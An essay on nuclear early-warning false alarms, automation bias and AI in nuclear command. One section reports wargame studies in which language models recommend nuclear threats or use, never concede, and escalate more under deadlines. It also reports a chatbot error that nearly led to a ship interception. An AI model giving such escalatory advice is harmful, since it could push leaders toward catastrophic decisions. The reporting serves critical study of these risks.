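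The Coons–Reed bill, on which the committee based its draft, also shows how rules might fail to cover warning software. It exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from its review requirements, and a program that interprets satellite data is arguably not a weapon. Other clauses apply to any "artificial intelligence capability", so lawyers could argue for either reading. The bill tries to define the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" of human judgement, but its two levels classify systems by how much harm a failure could do and don't specify what the person must know or do.

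Checks also take time. In Blair's timetable, a president who means to fire before the warheads land has seven minutes to decide. If a safeguard made an officer spend two more minutes examining the raw data before confirming an attack, the president would have five.

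## How people handled past false alarms

Warning officers have had to do this kind of checking in real incidents. The four most often cited are a simulated attack that appeared on American screens in November 1979, a faulty chip in June 1980, a Soviet satellite alarm in September 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. Nobody launched a weapon in any of them. They support the common view that having a human in the chain prevents accidental war, but less strongly than popular accounts suggest.

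### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and ICBMs, and in the Pentagon's war room. A later National Security Archive summary puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says the picture looked unmistakably like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and silos.

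Forces began to move at once. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went to their highest alert, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

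The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to declare with confidence that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the response time at six minutes, apparently counting only until satellite data failed to confirm the attack. Both figures are at least double the three minutes that Blair's timetable allows for assessing a warning.

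The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces the false alarm to a NORAD computer test. The test software simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Early press reports had mistakenly blamed a staff member for loading a training tape into the wrong computer. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

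It is unclear how far up the chain of command the alarm went. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defence secretary, retold a story from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. In that account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

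The Archive's 2012 account places this call in November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball 2019), revised after further documents came out, moves it to 3 June 1980. The time of the call fits the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The numbers fit less well, because the June fault replaced zeros with twos, which does not easily explain the figure of 250. The story is a second-hand memory and may merge two events. If it is roughly right, one of these false warnings came within a minute of reaching the president.

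### June 1980: zeros that turned into twos

On 3 June 1980 the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The SAC duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, but later it showed a launch of Soviet ICBMs. After that, the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

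Hart and Goldwater's Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), found that all the command posts had rejected the false attack data within minutes. Officers said they did so because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

The fault was in the communications equipment between the sensors and the command posts' screens. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's officers could not see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending.

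Some of the military response continued after officers knew the alarm was false. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, mainly to make sure everyone understood that there was no attack. Such a conference triggers standard precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. It sent out another false attack warning, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again.

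Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials were too quick to blame a cheap chip. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse, jumpier officers might have launched the bombers or done something more drastic.

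The officers had seemed confused after rejecting the data. Senators Hart and Goldwater worried that the officers might not have recognised a real attack if it had arrived just after a burst of false reports.

### How often alarms came

American officers had three levels of emergency call. Duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference whenever a sensor reading needed explaining. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference followed. The third level, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president.

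| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences | Missile attack conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| January–June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 or 3 | 0 |

Most of these figures come from Hart and Goldwater. The uncertain figure depends on whether 6 June counts. The senators leave it out, but GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, includes it. Either way, about 3% of the 147 possible threats went up to the second level.

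Only ranges are available for the longer period from 1977 to 1983. *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports 43 to 255 display conferences a year, apparently excluding routine ones, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. Those figures end in 1983, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events at NORAD had not stopped.

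Real missiles, rather than a malfunction, caused a false alarm in March 1980. The Soviet Union fired them from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In a memo to Brzezinski, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) recorded that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when tracking showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began.

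### September 1983: five missiles

Early on 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow, reported an American missile launch. It soon reported four more and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether he believed the warning. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

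The operators could also look at the satellites' pictures. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the pictures did not confirm a launch. Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that poor weather made a visual check impossible. The difference matters because a picture showing no missiles is evidence against an attack only if the picture is clear.

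Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He thought a sudden American attack unlikely even in that tense year, and he did not expect a real one to consist of only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier. Its perfect reliability rating for the alert made him more suspicious, because he thought a rating that high was impossible under those conditions. Yet he later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50". Investigators found that the software had mistaken sunlight for missile launches.

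It is uncertain how many minutes Petrov took. Chatham House estimates that the Soviet system allowed eight to 15 minutes for checks.

Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, thinks the computer sent the alarm up automatically and that it reached the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he pointed out that there were at least three more layers of assessment above Petrov. This differs from the popular version, in which Petrov saved the world by keeping the alarm from his superiors. Kimball, for example, writes that he "refused to pass the alert to Moscow".

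Podvig mainly argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. If its leaders had believed the alarm, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In 2022 Podvig was certain that somebody would have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called this only likely.

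Chatham House thinks the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear war because the two governments distrusted each other so badly. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month after mistaking it for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people aboard. But the institute accepts that the Soviet Union probably had no launch-on-warning posture, which makes "very easily" hard to defend. Podvig's case seems stronger, although he had to reconstruct the procedure largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

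### January 1995: a rocket to study the northern lights

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway. It rose to about 1,500 kilometres and looked to a Russian warning radar like a Trident, a missile launched from American submarines. Blair said in an interview for PBS Frontline's *Russian Roulette* that Trident submarines sometimes patrolled those waters and that Russian planners feared their missiles most. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice seems never to have reached the radar operators.

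In the alarming account, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, a duty general sent the alert to the highest levels and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. For "a few minutes" the Russians believed an American submarine had fired at them. The general may have feared that a single warhead could disable Russia's electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. If so, Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with a handful of missiles would not have reassured him.

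Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin was not shown how the briefcase worked until the day after the launch. Chatham House cannot tell whether Yeltsin became involved immediately, later that day or afterwards. Russia has never officially disclosed the details. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* concludes that the alarm seems to have reached the top of the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless, and notes that the military considered this proof that the system worked.

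The dispute matters because, if Yeltsin did consult his commanders over the briefcase during the alarm, this is the only one of the four incidents in which a false warning reached a leader who could order a launch.

### The same warning in a calm week and in a crisis

Petrov partly relied on his belief that an attack was unlikely to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much that belief matters:

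odds of an attack after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a warning is during an attack than without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite warning is 1,000 times more likely during an attack. In a calm week, an officer might put the odds of an attack at 1 to 100,000. The warning raises them to 1 to 100, a chance of about 1%. In a crisis, the officer might start from 1 to 100, and the same warning would raise the odds to 10 to 1, a chance of about 91%.

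A second warning could come from a radar that detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false report once in 1,000 times. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, this warning raises the chance of a real attack in a calm week from 1% to 91%. But if one in ten of the satellite's false alarms also produces a false radar report, perhaps because both sets of data pass through the same computer, the radar warning is only about ten times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. The chance then rises to just 9%, though an officer who wrongly assumed that the sensors were independent would still put it at 91%.

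| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, calm week | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite warning alone | 1% | 91% |
| Radar agrees, independent errors | 91% | 99.99% |
| Radar agrees, one in ten satellite errors shared | 9% | 99% |
| Radar should see missiles but does not | 0.01% | 9% |

The bottom row is closest to what happened in 1979 and 1980, when the displays were found to be false because the sensors showed no attack. Barrett notes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that requiring two kinds of sensor to agree does not screen out a fault that arises outside both of them, such as the 1980 chip failure. The officers caught that fault because SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD. With only NORAD's messages, they would have had less to compare.

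The absence of a missile detection is evidence against an attack only if the sensor should have detected one by then. In 1979, an empty satellite display was strong evidence of a false alarm because satellites detect a launch almost at once. When the satellites themselves produce the false alarm, as they did for Petrov, only radar can contradict it, and radar detects missiles later, perhaps too late to help within the decision time Blair describes.

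The American rules for a crisis seem to have made matters worse. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Blair, report that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (the general assessment of whether an attack was likely). Any two of the three were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence already counted as one, so a single false sensor report could be enough. NORAD also planned to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. In the example, the officer in a crisis would report high confidence at 91% without waiting to learn that the radars had detected nothing, which would have cut the figure to 9%.

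An officer who thinks an attack is unlikely will correctly dismiss 99% of warnings in calm weeks, but will also dismiss the real one, if it ever comes. A state can better withstand that mistake if it can retaliate after being hit, which may be why it was reasonable for Petrov to report a false alarm at odds of "50/50".

### Time and permission to doubt

Podvig considers the Soviet decision not to rely on launch on warning perhaps the most important safeguard, because it let leaders wait for proof of an attack. The officers handling these alarms needed a few more minutes of data more than they needed brilliant insight. NORAD took eight minutes to resolve the alarm in November 1979, and five minutes of tracking was enough in March 1980.

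They also needed to feel free to disbelieve the computer. Petrov had spent weeks debugging the warning computer, and Blair, who knew him, thought he had not been trained to follow a checklist and accept a computer's assessment as final. The satellites' designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the data, so contradicting the computers took some courage. The system was often faulty, which made it easier to doubt. It is harder to say whether officers would question a computer that was nearly always right, but experiments on trust in machines offer some evidence.

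In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that staff at only one centre obeyed. Staff at all the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it, contrary to standard procedure.

### Do people prevent accidents?

People caused some of the false alarms. In January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a warning radar in the Soviet Far East, and its commander ran the combat computer in training mode as a demonstration without telling his superiors. The training data showed a Chinese missile attack. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and officers called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. NORAD troubleshooters set off the second of the June 1980 alarms, and the 1995 alarm occurred after somebody failed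 to pass on a letter giving notice of a rocket launch.

Some of the remedies were automated. After June 1980, NORAD added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it, and an alarm that sounds when the system sends a real attack report. SAC's duty officers were also told to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A computer could make that comparison as well as a person could. The incidents are better evidence for independent checks, whether by people or machines, than for human judgement in particular.

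Four successes are also a small sample. If officers missed one in five serious false alarms, they would still catch four in a row about 41% of the time.

Then there is the problem of who gets to write the history. Imagine 1,000 versions of the Cold War with four serious alarms each, any of which would start a nuclear war if nobody caught it. In half of them people catch 99% of alarms, and in the other half only 80%. About 480 of the first 500 escape war, but so do 205 of the second 500. Historians in all 685 surviving versions would find the same perfect record, and 30% of them would be living with the bad safeguards. Their survival is some evidence that the safeguards are good, but much less than a perfect record seems to be. (Some philosophers would deny that it is evidence at all, since nobody would have been around to observe the alternative.)

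Secrecy distorts the history further. The Soviet public did not learn of Petrov's alarm until the 1990s, and outsiders did not know about an American false alert of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known, but he describes the record as fragmentary.

The selection problem is less severe for mistakes at the lower levels, because the world survives them and someone may write them down. Historians know, for example, that one Soviet command centre obeyed the mistaken order and that SAC's crews started their engines twice in four days. This leaves a real but patchy record of successes and failures at the lower levels, and almost none at the top. No American missile attack conference had taken place as of October 1980, Barrett and colleagues knew of none by 2013, and the one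 possible Russian equivalent is the disputed story of Yeltsin's briefcase. The officers who caught the false alarms were mostly duty staff and commanders, whereas the human-decision rules protect the president's decision.

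## When human approval becomes a formality

The officers in those incidents doubted their screens and had other data to compare them with. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how, during the war with Iran in spring 2026, the American military nearly acted on a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Several people had already handled the report when aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials then looked at the underlying intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

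Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the Chinese ship's manifest. Its mistaken answer reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war".

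People took part at every stage, much as the human-decision rules require. The officials who stopped the operation had time to re-examine the evidence, but a president with only seven minutes to decide might not have.

### How an approval loses its value

When a warning officer confirms an attack, the president takes the confirmation as evidence. How much it is worth depends on a ratio:

strength of an approval = chance of approving a real warning ÷ chance of approving a false one

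In the earlier example of a calm week, a satellite warning alone meant a 1% chance of a real attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an officer who studies the raw data confirms 95% of real warnings and 10% of false ones. The ratio of those two rates is 9.5, so a confirmation raises the chance of an attack to about 9%. Another officer usually goes along with the machine, and confirms 95% of real warnings and 90% of false ones. That ratio is barely above 1, so a confirmation leaves the chance at about 1%. The president receives the same confirmation from either officer, but it is a formality when the ratio is close to 1.

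Approval may become a formality because the officer trusts the machine too much. An officer who wants to check may see only what the machine has selected, as in the imaginary warning centre, or may receive a conclusion without the evidence behind it, as readers of the ship report did. Checking also takes minutes that the officer may not have.

Procedures can also make approval the easy choice. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

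The American nuclear procedure has the safer default, since nothing launches unless the president orders it. But some pressures work like a default in favour of launching. The duty officer recommends a course, the aide presents cards listing strike options, and the missiles in silos may be lost if the president waits. These pressures could easily make a president see waiting as the reckless choice.

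### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its record justifies. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine does better.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice; for example, a warning officer might confirm a false alarm. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert; an officer might overlook a real attack that the warning system missed.

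Their example of algorithm aversion is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

The aim is trust that matches the machine's performance, which researchers call calibration. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that overconfidence does little harm when the machine is a calculator splitting a restaurant bill, but could do a great deal when it is an algorithm that looks for missile launches and was trained on too little data. Calibration is unusually hard for such an algorithm because nobody has a record of how any warning system performs in a real nuclear attack.

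Petrov was right to distrust his faulty satellite system, but people tend to trust reliable machines too much. In a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

This can eat up much of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose one warning system gives a wrong verdict in 1 case in 100, and its officers, who are used to this, catch 90% of the errors. One error in 1,000 cases gets through. A second system is wrong in only 1 case in 1,000, but its officers have almost never seen it fail and catch 10% of the errors. Nine errors in 10,000 cases get through. The machine is ten times better, and the arrangement as a whole is about 10% better. (The numbers are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller.)

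### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

The largest experiment on this in a security setting is probably Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see the whole plane clearly.

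In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

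These results measure reliance, and some of that reliance was sensible. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

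| | Young, university-educated public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials compared | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials compared | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a safeguard, because it leaves out the trials in which the AI was right. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On that measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. They also took more notice of how well the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5% of trials when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public's rates were almost the same either way.

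Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But the row probably exaggerates distrust. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the easier trials with AI advice. Yet 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice. That makes about 519 trials, and the researchers count 516. So the figure seems to include cadets whose first answer was right and who kept it when the AI agreed. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

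Neither experiment involved nuclear weapons. Identifying an aircraft is similar to an analyst's work of deciding what a sensor has detected, but has little in common with a president's choice. The cadets were volunteers who earned a few bonus points in a course, and nobody would die if they made a mistake. Participants also had to answer before they received the advice. An officer who sees the machine's answer first has no earlier answer to defend, and might accept the machine's answer more often than the participants did.

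### Language models in imaginary nuclear crises

The adviser in those experiments only identified aircraft. Language models can also recommend what to do, and researchers have been testing what they recommend in a nuclear crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, often suddenly and in rare cases to the point of using nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Those models are now obsolete, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

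*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight later models as advisers. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of these, the model had to recommend how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate, choosing from five options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

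In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The vast majority of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini had the highest rates of recommending both nuclear use (1.9% of answers) and no escalation (58%). Seven of the eight models chose the nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three of the eight chose them more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response.

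The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same recommendation on only 43% of the escalation questions.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. The models chose their moves simultaneously, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a move with a more drastic one to simulate accidents.

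| Share of the model's games in which it reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model in any game used any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

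GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the change.

No person received advice in either study, so neither can show whether a leader would follow it. Payne's models played a contest in which one side won, which may have discouraged concessions. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how anyone does or should use a model, and that their results are not evidence that any model is fit for nuclear decisions. Developers have since released newer models.

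In the studies, the five runs did not all agree on most of the escalation questions, so a trusting aide who asks a model only once may pass on advice that looks more settled than it is. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, but it would also let the aide keep asking until the model recommended what the aide already wanted to do. GPT-5.2's behaviour also suggests that tests without time pressure can mislead. A model that is cautious in them may advise something much more drastic when time is short, as it always would be in a decision to launch on warning.

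### Numbed and overloaded leaders

Even accurate information may not lead to a sound decision, according to Slovic and Lin's (2026) article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in October in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin works on technology and security. They argue that AI could help cause a nuclear war just by shaping the information that reaches leaders, who already struggle with decisions on this scale. It would not have to launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm.

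They describe a weakness called psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims and sometimes shrink as the number rises. Another weakness is narrow attention, because an immediate goal such as saving troops can crowd out consequences that are larger but harder to picture, such as ruined harvests. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, calls a bias of this kind the prominence effect. She lists it with three others that affect leaders, including the illusion of validity (roughly, too much confidence in one's own reading of the evidence). A neatly formatted report on a ship's cargo could well encourage that illusion.

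Slovic and Lin's main evidence is a survey experiment from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner, with no further deaths among American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those who read that it would kill 2 million.

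When the researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side, the one that would kill 100,000 people looked moderate next to the one that would kill 2 million. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%.

Unlike the aircraft task, this was a nuclear decision, but ordinary citizens made it, with no AI, false warning or deadline. It suggests that an AI program that drafts the president's options could make a nuclear strike more likely by adding a worse strike that almost nobody would pick. Better data would not prevent this, because it could happen even if every casualty estimate on the list were correct.

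Slovic and Lin add that AI can now produce warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them. In their example, software correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official has to decide what the movement means. The survey did not test overload, so this part of their case has less evidence behind it. In the last minutes before a launch, a president gets a one-minute briefing and is more likely to have too little information than too much. Overload seems more likely in the days or hours beforehand, when staff are sorting through reports and leaders are judging how likely an attack is. A stream of ambiguous alerts could raise leaders' estimate of that risk, which would make them more ready to believe a false warning.

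### Whether training and design can help

Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their own worst impulses. Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful about people, and read the cadets' results as initial evidence that training and practice can reduce automation bias, which much of the older literature on crises treats as hard to change.

The evidence for training is encouraging but thin. The experiment compared cadets with the public but did not train anyone, and the two groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with the cadets' courses. Neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would fall for wrong advice. Being a cadet did, perhaps because of military training in making decisions or because of the kind of person the academy admits. On Horowitz and Kahn's curve, people with a moderate background in AI switched more often than people with almost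 none. If the curve also describes what happens as a person learns, a short course could even do harm.

Interface design has somewhat better support. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely if they are simplistic or take a lot of effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Senator Gillibrand's rule would require that the accountable person have the information to understand the basis for an output. An explanation might satisfy a rule like this and still make the officer trust the output too readily.

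In a warning centre, independent verification could mean showing officers the raw sensor data and recording their judgement before they see the computer's assessment, as the aircraft experiments did. It could also mean a second data feed that bypasses the software, like the partial one that helped Strategic Air Command in June 1980.

Managers could also slip simulated false warnings into officers' routine work, as airport security does with fake images of weapons in X-ray scans. Officers would then see the machine fail often enough to keep doubting it. Their superiors would learn how often officers approve a false warning, which they need to know to judge whether an approval means anything. The simulations would have to stay inside the warning centre to avoid a repeat of November 1979, when test data reached the live displays.

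Showing options side by side is standard advice for careful decisions, but in the Iran survey it raised support for nuclear use overall while cutting support for the worst option. Some designs that look sensible will still go wrong, which is a reason to test a display on people before any president relies on it.

Another remedy would be to give an officer the duty of arguing that the warning is false and the right to put that case to the president directly. Support for this comes mostly from incidents, such as the boarding of the Chinese ship, which officials stopped because they went back and questioned the report. The aircraft experiments tested people one at a time, so they cannot show whether a dissenter would change a group's mind. The briefing also lasts only one minute, which would leave a dissenter little time to speak.

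Organisations can undo the benefits of training and good screen design. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officials who wrote them, and an operator's good judgement may not help. Dissent also requires a leader who tolerates it. McDermott notes that many of the newer nuclear powers have highly personal regimes, in which institutions restrain the leader less. An officer there might have excellent training and a well-designed screen and still think it safer to agree.

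## How automation changes the time available

An officer also needs time to question a warning. In *On the Precipice*, a January 2026 report for the Federation of American Scientists, Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so allow a longer conference with more advisers. He also warns that automation could leave too little time for meaningful deliberation.

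Software can shorten the staff work before and after the president's decision, but it cannot lengthen a missile's flight time. The time the president gains depends on how much of that work software can take over and on how commanders and adversaries respond to the faster system.

### What AI does in the launch chain

Missile warning has used automation for decades. Hays writes that by the 1970s, American satellites could automatically pick out a missile's heat from the background. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking a possible launch and people deciding what it means. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following a programmer's rules, could take over more of the interpretation.

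Governments keep most details of how they use AI in nuclear command secret. Lin (2025) noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public does not know how any country uses it for any specific task. Hays reports that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the "critical decision nodes" of its command system.

STRATCOM's commanders clearly want to use AI. Anthony Cotton, then the commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that his successor, Richard Correll, spoke at a 2026 symposium of modernising nuclear command and of integrating AI. But Correll listed these as separate tasks, so his remark doesn't show that the military is putting AI into nuclear command.

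Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though it was also adding AI to the cyber defences of nuclear command. That September, Isabelle Williams wrote more urgently in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already moving into intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. The accounts are compatible because Williams includes the surrounding systems that shape what leaders believe in a crisis.

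| Step | What AI could do | Status in late 2026 | Minutes in Blair's timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Recognise a missile's heat | Deployed, as older automation | 1 |
| Assessment | Reject false tracks | In development in 2024 | 3 |
| Assessment | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | Planned; the Pentagon is seeking technology | Part of the same 3 |
| Options and briefing | Prepare and compare options | In development, according to Cotton in 2024 | 1 |
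| Sending the order | Choose the fastest secure route | Proposed by a general in 2025 | 2 |
| Every step | Defend the networks | Work under way | None directly |

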